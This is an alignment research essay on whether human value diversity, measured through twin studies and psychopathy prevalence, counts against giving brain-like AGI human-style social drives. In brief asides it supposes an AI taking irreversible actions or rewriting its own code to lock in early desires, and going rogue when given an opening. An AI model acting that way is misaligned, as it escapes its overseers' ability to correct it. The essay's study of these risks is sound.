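# Does the diversity of human values count against building AI that forms values the way brains do?

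## How brains come to value things, and the argument from human diversity

Researchers in AI alignment try to build AI systems whose goals fit what people want. Some of them study brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation use the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. Some propose making such a system safe by giving it innate drives like human social instincts and letting it learn its values, as people do. The idea appeals mainly because people often come to care about one another this way. The main worry is that people start with much the same drives but end up devoted to different gods, nations, hobbies and feuds, so the process seems too unpredictable to trust with a powerful AI.

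An innate drive is a source of reward or displeasure that exists before any learning, such as hunger or discomfort at another's pain. Its close counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score, is the reward function. This is the rule that sets how much reward each situation gives. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, treats innate drives as the dozens of entries in the brain's own reward function. In an AI, the designer writes the reward function in code.

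### Why genes cannot point at a friend

A person's genome is complete at conception, but their concept of a particular friend, say Ana, forms years later from experience, in neurons that nobody could have identified in advance. So no gene can specify "give reward when the neurons for Ana are active".

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, first posted in 2024). On this view the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns from scratch. It finds patterns in sensory input, then patterns among those patterns, and builds an enormous model of the world in which nothing has a label. An entry might amount to "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Yet some of these entries set off strong feelings. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter in the online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance,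 Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark stings immediately, although people did not evolve a specific response to Rita, politics or English grammar.

AI designers face the same difficulty. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays on how values form, includes Alex Turner's argument that human values are inaccessible to the genome. An engineer who wants an AI to care about trees cannot write code, before training, that will find the concept "tree" inside the finished network, and Turner argues that genes face the same problem with concepts in the brain. He doubts that genes could solve it by encoding where the concept of a person forms relative to the visual areas, because people blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas and still care about other people.

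Genes do tightly control the places where nerves from the senses enter the brain. A gene-built circuit can therefore respond to a crude pattern, such as two dark blobs above a third, and a learning process can transfer that response to a proper concept. Goslings are an example. In the 13th to 16th hour after hatching, a gosling fixes on some conspicuous object and follows it from then on. In the mechanism Byrnes sketches, a simple visual detector reacts to anything vaguely mother-like, and each reaction trains a second circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the critical period ends, the training stops permanently, and the second circuit then supplies a reward for staying close to that one object. The genes contain no description of the particular goose the gosling follows. In nature, goslings almost always fix on their mother because she is what they see, but without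 her they attach themselves to objects such as boots and boxes.

An experiment on rats shows a more flexible link. Quintin Pope, the other founder of shard theory, described it in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, though they had never had a good experience with it. Pope's explanation, which he shares with Byrnes, is that genes build a predictor for the sensation of salt in the mouth. Over the rat's life, the predictor becomes tied to what the rat learns about where salt comes from. When the body runs short of salt, an innate circuit makes anything that activates the predictor attractive, including the sprayer.

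Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists doubt that the cortex starts out so empty, and hold that much of the mind's machinery is innate. If they are right, genes constrain human values more directly than Byrnes and Turner believe, and an AI that copied only the brain's drives and learning would lack some of those constraints.

### From discomfort to concern for one person

Drive attachment is the process by which an innate drive makes a learned concept desirable or aversive. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* contains the most detailed proposal for how this happens with concern for others. To illustrate its steps, suppose Tom is six and Ana has just joined his class.

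Ana falls over in the playground and cries. Gene-built detectors in Tom's brainstem respond to human faces, voices and ways of moving. They switch on an internal signal that amounts to "thinking of another person". They also pull Tom's eyes and attention towards Ana, so his cortex is now occupied with her.

For a fraction of a second, the same signal turns Tom's attention away from the state of his own body. The concepts of feeling active in his cortex at that moment are ones he associates with what he sees, such as pain and fright. Tom's brain also contains a predictor that has learned, from the times Tom himself got hurt, to predict displeasure when the concept of being hurt is active, and it does so now. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and much shorter than what people normally mean by empathy.

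Two signals have now reached the hypothalamus and brainstem, the old regions at the base of the brain that house the innate drives. One indicates that another person is present, and the other indicates displeasure. A circuit built by genes can respond to the two signals together without containing any information about Ana, playgrounds or grazed knees.

The circuit's next response depends on a setting that ranges from friend to enemy. Ana shared her biscuits last week, and good experiences like that push the setting towards friend, so Tom feels displeasure at her distress. If the setting were at enemy, the same circuit would give him a small reward, the pleasure people take in a rival's misfortune. The size of the reaction also depends on arousal, which tracks how much is at stake for Tom in dealing with Ana.

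Predictors in Tom's brain then learn to associate this brief, innate discomfort with what he was thinking about when it came, which was Ana. After enough such episodes, the thought of Ana being unhappy is unpleasant and the thought of her being happy is pleasant, even when she is at home with a cold. Tom now has a lasting concern for her and starts to plan around her, for example by saving her a seat or asking to visit.

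Experimental evidence supports the last step. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports a study in *Psychological Science* in which participants began to care more about someone after experimenters linked that person's joy to the participants' own rewards. The effect outlasted the rewards. The study is evidence about the learning, but it doesn't settle what the circuits are. Byrnes is most confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the empathetic simulation. He calls the specific circuits for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best".

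If the sketch is even roughly right, it also shows how people's values can come to differ. The friend-or-enemy setting depends on a person's history, so the same drive can produce kindness towards one neighbour and malice towards another. The balance between motives can also vary. Byrnes describes a person who reacts weakly to people at the edge of her vision and strongly to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when the other person is thinking about *her*, so she learns to want admiration more than she learns to want others to be well. In someone else, the same circuit would have produced mostly compassion.

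### Two accounts of how values form

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and begins with almost no content, and a steering subsystem, the hypothalamus and brainstem, which holds the innate drives. The learning subsystem models the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem supplies reward and displeasure, and all human desires, including the desire for justice, trace back to it directly or indirectly. In *Two paths forward*, another chapter of the 2022 series, Byrnes concludes that suitable innate social instincts plus suitable life experience give an AI prosocial goals. Prosocial means disposed to help, cooperate with and avoid harming others, at some sacrifice to oneself. Byrnes insists that an AI needs both the instincts and the experience, and experience alone did not make wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving human homes become like people.

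Shard theory, the view of Pope and Turner, holds that values are influences on decisions, built up by past reward and activated by particular contexts. Each influence is called a shard. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the standard example. A friend smiles, the smile triggers reward, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this creates a friendship shard, which pushes the person towards spending time with the friend whenever the friend is near. A person has many shards, which compete and bargain over plans. Pope told AXRP that, since nobody can write down everything that matters in human values, the best course for AI is to reproduce the process that generates them. Similarly, a painter who copies a painting by hand will match the texture of the brushwork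 without having thought of it, whereas a photograph captures only what the camera records.

The two accounts agree on most of the relevant points. Both hold that the brain learns its concepts from experience, that genes influence values mainly through reward circuits and similar mechanisms, and that concern for others is learned but has an innate cause. Neither treats people as blank slates, and Pope roughly expects genes and environment to each account for about half of the variation in any human trait. The accounts differ over present-day AI. Pope thinks that deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, already closely resembles human learning, whereas Byrnes regards language models as a different class of algorithm and applies the argument only to a future brain-like system.

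### The objection

Put as an argument, the worry about human diversity runs as follows.

1. People start life with much the same innate drives, and those drives attach to very different things in different people and cultures.
2. An AI that formed its values by the same process would inherit this looseness. Its designers could know its drives exactly and still not know what it would come to value.
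3. A very powerful AI needs a tighter guarantee than that, because it could do damage that nobody could undo.
4. Designers should therefore not trust this process to form the values of a very powerful AI.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) contains some of the evidence against Byrnes's own programme. It says that the innate detectors for other people reliably extend to family members and reliably don't extend to bacteria, but that individuals and cultures differ on cases in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies. The wish for approval leads to even more varied values. It can make one person proud of their expertise in wine and another proud of their expertise in Disney princesses, depending on whom they happened to admire. On the second premise, Byrnes warns that the same drives may not produce the same behaviour in an AI, because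 human drives have always worked together with a human body, culture and speed.

One main reply is that the differences in people's values are mostly harmless, because most people are reliably prosocial, whatever they worship or collect. The other is that a designer writes an AI's reward function and arranges its early training, and so has more control over it than any parent or society has over a child.

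Both replies cast doubt on the word "same" in the first premise. People do not start life with quite the same drives. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes notes that the wish to be liked and admired varies a great deal from person to person and seems almost absent in some psychopaths, much as some people are more sensitive to pain or hunger than others. To the extent that people value different things because their drives differ, their diversity is not evidence that one set of drives leads to many outcomes.

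### Three sources of spread

A simple formula keeps the possibilities apart:

values = f(reward function, experience, chance)

In people, the reward function is the set of innate drives. Experience is upbringing, culture and everything else that happens to a person, and chance means accidents of brain development and random noise in nerve cells. Any of the three can produce a taste for sweets. Pope mentions reward circuits that weight sugar heavily, but a grandmother who baked or a lucky first bite could have the same effect.

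Call the differences between the values that one process produces, from one individual or training run to the next, its spread. If spread is measured as statistical variance, and the three inputs vary independently, it divides into parts:

total spread = part due to reward functions + part due to experience + part due to chance + part due to their combinations

The last part is included because the inputs can modify one another. In Byrnes's example of the woman who reacts only to eye contact, an inborn difference in arousal determines which experiences train her. In real families the inputs are also not independent, since parents provide both a child's genes and the home environment.

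The diversity we see in human values comes partly from differences in people's reward functions and partly from differences in experience and chance. The second premise depends only on the spread that remains when the reward function stays fixed while experience and chance vary. A designer can eliminate the differences in reward function by giving every copy of an AI the same one. How much that helps depends on how much of human diversity comes from those differences.

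Designers only partly control what an AI experiences. They choose its data and early surroundings, but a brain-like AGI would go on learning after its release, from a world nobody designed. *Two paths forward* compares designers to parents, who often succeed in shaping a child's behavior at home, then see the adult form other habits in a distant city. Byrnes therefore starts by assuming that the effect of early training wears off. He qualifies this assumption because people from very different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life, and because an AI might take irreversible actions, or rewrite its own code to lock in its early desires, long before the effect could wear off.

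The designer has no useful control over chance. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run, makes the run repeatable but doesn't let the designer choose in advance what values the run will produce.

Human evidence can help estimate how much each part contributes, but the estimates do not automatically apply to AI. Byrnes distinguishes an easy argument for safety from a hard one. The easy argument is to look at how people turn out, but it requires an AI to be within the human range in every respect, and it will not be. It will probably grow up without a human body in a human community, its designers will have understood only some of the relevant brain circuits, and it may have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold. That leaves the hard argument, which requires knowing how f works, meaning which drives, combined with which experiences,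 produce which values. Byrnes describes that knowledge as a textbook that nobody has written yet, and studies of human variation can contribute to it.

### How much spread is too much

The third premise requires a tighter guarantee but doesn't specify what must be guaranteed. People who discuss the question tend to have one of three standards in mind, and a process can meet one while failing another.

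The strictest standard about harm is *never disastrous*, which means that no AI the process produces does catastrophic damage. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, defends a version of it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead it to behave safely in every situation it actually meets that gives it an opening to go rogue. A weaker standard is *good on average*, under which some bad results are acceptable if good ones outweigh them. This is roughly how societies treat the raising of children. The third standard is *hitting a specified target*, which means that the AI ends up with the goal its designers chose, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects.

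Suppose that ninety-nine people in a hundred would use absolute power decently and one would commit atrocities. The process that formed them is good on average, but if the wrong person gets the power, it fails the standard of never being disastrous. Now suppose that all hundred are kind but each want a different future. The process then avoids disaster, but it is useless for producing a particular set of values chosen in advance.

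Ordinary human diversity is therefore strong evidence against using this process to give an AI a specific goal. Byrnes does not propose using it that way. He contrasts "controlled" AGI, where the designers have a specific goal in mind, with social-instinct AGI, where confidence rests on the drives that gave rise to the goals. If the standard is that the AI must never be disastrous, the diversity people notice most, in religion, taste and politics, is weak evidence against the process. The relevant evidence is how often the process produces someone without concern for others, and whether decent people stay decent when nobody can check them.

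Turner proposed comparing processes by asking how badly misaligned two agents would be with each other if they came from slightly different starting settings, such as different reward functions or built-in learning tendencies. This comparison does not require settling whose values are right. Turner posed it as a question, without a formula. One natural reading is to ask how the first agent would rate the outcome if the second had its way. If a small change in the settings produces agents that would each regard the other's rule as a catastrophe, a small error in copying the human drives could be fatal. If the agents could accept each other's choices, designers have some room for mistakes.

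This measure covers only the looseness described in the objection. Two agents that both want nothing but paperclips agree perfectly, so a good score doesn't show that an agent's values are good. Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent, but their starting settings are almost exactly alike, so any differences in their values must come from experience and chance.

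## Identical twins: how much values differ when the genes are the same

Identical twins who grow up together are the closest human match to two training runs of one AI design. They develop from a single fertilised egg, so they share their innate drives and the genetic instructions for building a brain that learns. The same parents also raise them in the same home at the same time. Their genes do differ slightly. In *Heritability*, an essay on twin and adoption research, Byrnes cites an estimate that about 360 new mutations separate the average pair, which is very few in a genome of some three billion letters.

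The remaining differences between twins come from chance and from the details of their lives, such as who sat next to them at school. These differences give a rough human estimate of how much an AI's values would still vary after its designers had written its reward function and chosen its training environment.

### How twin studies divide up the differences

Twin researchers ask why the people in some population differ on a trait, and they divide the variance into three parts. Heritability, A, is the part that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, C, is whatever makes children of one home alike for reasons other than genes. The non-shared environment, E, is everything else, including chance and errors of measurement. With the total scaled to 1:

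A + C + E = 1

To separate the parts, researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who develop from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary between people. They measure how alike the twins are with a correlation, which is 0 if twins are no more alike than two people picked at random and 1 if they always score the same. Identical twins share all of A and C. Fraternal twins share all of C but only half of A. So:

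identical-twin correlation = A + C

fraternal-twin correlation = A/2 + C

Solving these equations gives:

A = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

C = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

E = 1 − identical-twin correlation

The formulas can be applied to real data from Ando and Kawamoto (2021), *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients*. They asked 461 pairs of adult Japanese twins how often they had helped family members, friends and strangers, for instance by lifting a stranger's luggage onto a train rack. For help to strangers, the correlation was 0.53 in identical twins and 0.36 in fraternal twins. The formulas give about 0.35 for A, 0.19 for C and 0.47 for E. Ando and Kawamoto's statistical model gives nearly the same estimates, but with wide margins of error. When help to strangers is analysed on its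 own, the shared environment could explain anywhere from none to almost half of the variance.

The formulas rest on several assumptions. One is that parents don't treat identical twins more alike because they know the twins are identical. Some parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have, and studies of these families generally support the assumption. Another is that the mother and father are no more alike genetically than any two people. When they are more alike, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas count the extra resemblance as an effect of the home.

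The formulas also assume that the effects of genes simply add up. Some effects may depend on particular combinations of genes, and fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the possible two-gene combinations. They then resemble each other less than half as much as identical twins do, and C can come out negative, which is impossible for a share of variance. This happens in the Japanese data on helping family members, where correlations of 0.45 and 0.15 give a C of −0.15. This could be sampling error, since only 134 of the pairs were fraternal. But Byrnes thinks that combinations of genes matter a great deal for personality and for many kinds of behaviour.

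*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that habits that parents pass to their children can produce the same pattern of family resemblance as genes, so researchers need data on separated families, such as adoptions, to tell the two apart.

These disputes are about how much of twins' resemblance comes from genes and how much from home. They mostly don't affect the comparison with AI, because an AI's designers control the counterparts of both. Designers need to know how much identical twins differ despite sharing genes and a home. That depends only on the correlation between identical twins, which researchers observe directly.

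### What researchers find when they measure values

Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. They defined values as abstract goals that affect people's decisions, and sorted them into four groups along two scales. One scale runs from self-transcendence, which includes concern for other people's welfare, to self-enhancement, the pursuit of power and achievement. The other runs between openness to change and conservation, which means tradition, conformity and security.

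In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range leaves out estimates too weak to reach significance, so it makes values look somewhat more heritable than the full set of results would. Effects of the shared environment were generally weaker than genetic effects, while the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

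*Values in middle childhood* describes a picture-based survey of 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, in which heritability varied by type of value. It was 29% for self-transcendence, 47% for self-enhancement and 31% for conservation, and the non-shared environment accounted for the rest. The survey found no genetic effect on openness to change.

Studies of related traits give similar results. Abramson and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, pooled the twin studies of empathy and estimated heritability at 48% for sharing other people's emotions and 27% for understanding them. If concern for others starts from a brief, involuntary sharing of feeling, as Byrnes proposes, the first figure is more relevant, and it suggests that people differ substantially in that starting point. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study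 of young adults, puts the heritability of concern for the environment at 53%.

Values are similar to other traits in this respect. Collins, in *Fifty years of twin studies*, quotes a pooled analysis of virtually all published twin research, which found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Byrnes writes that, among adults in rich countries, about half of the variance is associated with genes, about half with the non-shared environment, and almost none with the shared environment.

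The exceptions include some of the differences that make human values look so loosely constrained. Byrnes cites research in which the shared environment strongly affected which religion people belonged to and which political party they identified with, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. He thinks childhood surroundings set a default religion or party, and people then find a position within it that suits them. A Catholic and a Muslim may therefore differ mainly because of where they grew up, while differences among Catholics may come from temperament.

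Byrnes explains the pattern with an idea from reinforcement learning. A learner can only come to prefer options it has tried. By adulthood, people have had about 200,000 hours of experience, and everyone has tried being dishonest, antisocial or vain. Those who found it rewarding on balance kept doing it, so whether adults behave this way depends mostly on their drives. But few people consider living in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana. A child who grows up there is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because the option is familiar.

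If Byrnes is right, the reward function should matter most for basic social choices, such as whether to be honest or kind, and exposure should matter most for hobbies, places and creeds. That would be good news for designers, who care more about those social choices. But this is a hypothesis to explain the twin results, and the evidence on altruism doesn't fit it perfectly. When Ando and Kawamoto analysed the three kinds of helping together, the shared environment had a significant effect on helping strangers, though not on helping family or friends.

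### How far apart identical twins are

A correlation of 0.5 sounds high, but it leaves a large gap. Suppose two people's scores on some value each have a variance of 1 and correlate at r. The variance of the difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2r, so the typical gap, in standard deviations, is:

gap = √(2(1 − r))

For two unrelated people, r is 0 and the gap is √2, or about 1.41. For identical twins who correlate at 0.5, the gap is 1. Sharing genes and a home removes only 29% of the gap between strangers.

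Part of that gap is an illusion. People's answers to a questionnaire vary with their mood, and random errors make twins look less alike than they are. The usual correction divides the correlation by the reliability of the questionnaire, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how consistently it measures the trait:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ reliability

The Japanese questionnaire on helping friends had a reliability of 0.81. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between identical twins from 0.50 to 0.61 and shrinks the gap between them from 1.0 to 0.88. That gap is 38% smaller than the gap between strangers, so most of the difference remains.

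*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) provides the data to repeat the calculation for other traits. The survey included Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71, with 708 complete pairs among them. The table combines these results with those of Ando and Kawamoto.

| Trait | Identical-twin correlation | Reliability | Gap as measured | Gap after correction |
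|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family (Japan) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Helping friends (Japan) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Helping strangers (Japan) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Trust in other people (Norway) | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Preference for group hierarchy (Norway) | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Authoritarianism (Norway) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Any trait, two unrelated people | 0 | – | 1.41 | 1.41 |

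Preference for group hierarchy is the most worrying trait in the table. It is measured by agreement with statements such as "Some groups of people must be kept in their place", and nobody would want it in a powerful AI. Identical twins are only about a fifth closer to each other on this scale than strangers are. They are much closer on authoritarianism, the only trait in the Norwegian study with a clear effect of the shared environment.

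The correction can go badly wrong. Kleppesto and colleagues also measured altruism, with five questions about specific acts such as giving blood or pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. The twins correlated at about 0.40, but the reliability was only 0.42. Dividing one by the other gives 0.95, which would mean that identical twins are almost equally altruistic and that nearly all of the measured gap between them is error. The reliability figure is probably misleading, though. It reflects how well the five answers agree with one another, and they can differ for reasons other than error, since someone who gives blood may live where cars don't get stuck in snow. The Japanese questionnaire had 21 questions and much better reliability, so its corrected gaps of 0.84 to 0.94 are more believable.

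The gap is hard to explain, whatever its exact size. Byrnes reports that researchers have measured the obvious candidates, which are differences in parental treatment, friends, teachers and, for ordinary siblings, birth order, and found no effect they can distinguish from zero. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer called this the "gloomy prospect", because it suggests that no small set of experiences explains why siblings differ. The remaining explanations are measurement error, biological noise in the growing brain and immune system, and luck, such as a friend introducing one twin to a future spouse.

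This doesn't help an AI designer work out which experiences to control. But unlike a parent, a designer can give two training runs exactly the same data in the same order. Any differences between them would then come from chance, and experiments with trained networks can measure how large those differences are.

### Do heritable values refute shard theory?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that the heritability of values contradicts shard theory. He thought Pope and Turner had revived a version of the blank slate, in which people inherit a few crude reward circuits and learn everything else. He pointed out that moral, religious and political values are all moderately heritable, with political values at about 40%. He reasoned that if genes only set up simple circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. Yet the heritability of many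 traits rises with age. He added that genes influence structure throughout the cortex, including the parts that shard theory treats as mostly learned.

Miller also disputed the argument that genes cannot locate a learned concept in the brain. Natural selection produced spines and retinas by keeping the genetic variants that worked, and this didn't require genes to detect the finished organ. Miller saw no reason why a fear of death would have evolved differently.

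Turner answers that a trait can be heritable without genes encoding its content. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution can hardly have hardwired algebra, since our ancestors had no use for it. Genes might instead affect how the regions that end up doing mathematics are initially connected, or how they learn. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner lists what genes plausibly specify: the brain's learning architecture, its broad systems of reinforcement and prediction, and the settings that control learning in each region. People who differ in any of these could develop different values.

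Byrnes emphasised differences in reward. If people have different innate reward functions, they will gradually find the ways of living that suit them. Byrnes imagined Alice, whose drives would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas but who never hears them in her sheltered childhood. She is not an authoritarian as a child, but when she meets the arguments as an adult, they appeal to her. On this account, heritability should rise with age, and it does. Pope noted the same pattern in artificial reinforcement learners, which act at random at first and whose reward functions shape their behaviour more and more as training continues.

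These replies show that heritability does not refute shard theory. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with differences in their genes, whatever the causal route. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society despises and neglects children with red hair, so genes for red hair are associated with low test scores even though they do not affect the brain. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) reports a real case of an indirect route. The study used a score combining many genetic variants to predict neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, and found that the score was also related to people's priorities across the whole range of values. Genes that affect how readily someone feels threatened seem to influence what that person comes to think important.

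Miller's criticism still matters for anyone who wants to copy the process. In the Japanese study, genetic effects specific to altruism were larger than those it shared with general personality traits. That fits Byrnes's view that people have distinct social drives, but it fits equally well with the specialised machinery Miller has in mind, and twin data cannot show which is right. Designers who copied the drives but neglected the learning settings might not get the values they expected.

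The two sides of the argument from human diversity largely agree that a good part of the difference in people's values is associated with inborn differences in their learning settings and drives, and that copies of one AI would not differ in these ways.

### From twins to training runs

If the human figures carried over directly, we could learn only a limited amount about one run of an AI by testing another. If the corrected correlation were 0.6 and the first run were two standard deviations more caring than average, which would put it in the top few per cent, the best guess for the second run would be 1.2 standard deviations above average. With normally distributed scores, the second run would have about a one in fifteen chance of being less caring than average.

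But less caring than average may still be very caring. Standard deviations measure differences relative to the spread in a population, not their absolute size. Byrnes gives the example of how many arms people have. Almost everyone has two, and most exceptions are due to accidents, so heritability is low. In a twin study, identical twins would be barely more alike than strangers, and the formula would give a gap of nearly 1.4 standard deviations. Yet the process that gives people arms is extremely reliable. Concern for others could be similar, with nearly everyone well above the level that safety requires, or the lower end of the ordinary range could already be dangerous, and the twin gap would be the same either way.

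The questionnaires make the problem worse. Surveys of values mostly measure which values people rank highest, and someone who ranks achievement above helping others may still be horrified by cruelty. The altruism scales count helpful acts, which depend partly on opportunity. Neither kind of survey tests what a person would do with great power and no risk of punishment. Two twins could score a full standard deviation apart on every scale in the table without either being a danger to the people around them.

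Twin studies also understate what a different environment could do. Both twins normally live in the same country and period, so anything that affects everyone there adds nothing to the differences between them. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) made this point about happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*. Earlier studies had found virtually no effect of the shared environment, but they compared people within countries and so missed differences in average well-being between nations. Byrnes likewise limits the finding that upbringing has little lasting effect to the range of reasonably common middle-class childhoods. Extreme neglect and AI training both fall outside that range. A small C in human families is therefore no evidence that an AI's training environment would matter little.

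Finally, extreme differences in values may have different causes from ordinary ones. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls and boys*, a twin study of children's values, estimates heritability at 34% to 49% across the whole range of scores. Among girls with unusually low self-transcendence, however, genes accounted for 76% of the group's difference from other girls. If the same holds for adults who have no concern for others, a fixed, well-chosen reward function would prevent more of the worst outcomes than the figures for the whole range suggest. Twin studies of callous traits could show whether it does.

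## Psychopathy: people in whom concern for others does not develop

Most people come to care about at least some others, and people with psychopathy are the clearest exception. They feel little empathy or remorse and readily deceive and exploit others, yet they can be intelligent and charming and seem normal. Anyone who hopes to produce a caring AI by a human-like process needs to know how often that process fails this badly in people, and why.

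### Definition and measurement

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) traces the modern concept to Hervey Cleckley, who distinguished psychopathy from crime in the 1940s. He defined it by personality traits: a lack of remorse or shame, shallow feelings, an inability to love, and a convincing appearance of normality. On this definition, many criminals do not have psychopathy, and some people with psychopathy never commit a crime.

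The standard test for psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which Robert Hare published in 1991. A rater interviews the person, reads their case files and scores each of 20 traits and behaviours from 0 to 2. Most researchers count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy, and some use 25 to identify a milder, "subclinical" level. Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and some items concern a criminal record, such as juvenile delinquency or revoked parole. The checklist may therefore miss callous people who have never been caught.

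Most studies outside prisons use questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Three of the studies that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average as psychopathic. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of the reference population would meet that cutoff, however callous or kind its members are.

In children, psychologists speak of callous-unemotional traits, such as weak empathy and little guilt, rather than psychopathy. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, treat these traits as a sign of a higher risk of psychopathy in adulthood.

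### How common it is

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

| Group | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Measured with the PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Measured with other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5.0% |
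| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The PCL-R figure of 1.2% is close to the 1% that *Psychopathy and dangerousness* attributes to Hare. The 1.2% comes from the most thorough instrument but is based on few people. One sample consisted of American managers and another left out men with antisocial personality disorder, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The choice of instrument may also matter less than it appears to in the table. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument and sample type together, sample type still clearly affected the rate, while the effect of the instrument narrowly missed statistical significance.

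A newer survey, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022), gives a lower figure. The researchers applied six definitions, based on competing theories, to the personality questionnaires of 682 people. They put psychopathy at about 0.55%, or roughly four people in the sample, and the subclinical level at about 1.65%. Psychology students had recruited the participants from their relatives and friends, who may have been easier to get along with than average.

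Researchers also disagree about whether psychopathy is a distinct kind of mind or the far end of traits that everyone has to some degree. In their 2021 review, Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally favours a continuum. Psychopathy scores are related to ordinary personality traits, and most studies designed to detect a separate group also support a continuum. Some critics reject the concept altogether. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* describes the view of one of them, Larsen, who calls psychopathy a "zombie idea". Larsen argues that even Ted Bundy, the serial killer often cited as the classic case, had delusions, low self-esteem and other problems that the label hides.

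If psychopathy is a continuum, 1.2% is the share of people above a cutoff that researchers chose, and many more people fall just below it.

### What twins show about the causes

*Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), by Essi Viding and colleagues, reports the first twin study of strong psychopathic tendencies in young children. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins. The researchers selected the children rated at least 1.3 standard deviations above average for callousness and looked at how callous their twins were.

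Suppose, for illustration, that the selected children score on average 2 standard deviations above the mean, their identical twins 1.4 and their fraternal twins 0.7. The identical twins are then 70% as far above the mean as the selected children, and the fraternal twins 35%. Doubling the difference between these percentages, as in ordinary twin studies, gives an estimate that genes account for 70% of the selected group's distance from the mean. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* reports a similar actual estimate of 67%.

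The researchers also found that among antisocial children who were callous, genes had an extremely strong influence on antisocial behaviour and the shared environment had none. Among those who were not callous, both had a moderate influence. Antisocial behaviour apparently develops in different ways, and it depends much more on genes in callous children.

Later studies broadly agree. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, cite heritability estimates from 36% to 78%. They followed 8,958 pairs of twins from age 7 to 16 and found that genes accounted for 76.5% of the variance in children's baseline callousness. But callousness isn't fixed, since scores at ages 7 and 16 correlated at only 0.31. Genes and the non-shared environment each explained about 43% of the differences in how children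 changed, and these genes were mostly different from those that affected the baseline.

Callousness may also have more than one origin. Some callous children are anxious as well, and researchers have linked this combination to abuse and other adversity. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,196 American children from poorer neighbourhoods and 13,486 British children. In both groups, the non-shared environment had more influence on callousness in more anxious children. In the British group, genes also seemed to have less influence in these children. An earlier study of extreme cases found no significant difference, but it included only 119 children who were both callous and anxious. In some callous children, adversity such as early neglect may therefore have kept ordinary social drives from developing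 into concern for others.

These studies support one another less than independent studies would, because the 2005 study, Takahashi and colleagues' study and the larger of Tomlinson and colleagues' samples all draw on the same group of British twins. In the later two studies, parents, mostly mothers, also rated both twins, which can make the twins look more alike than they are.

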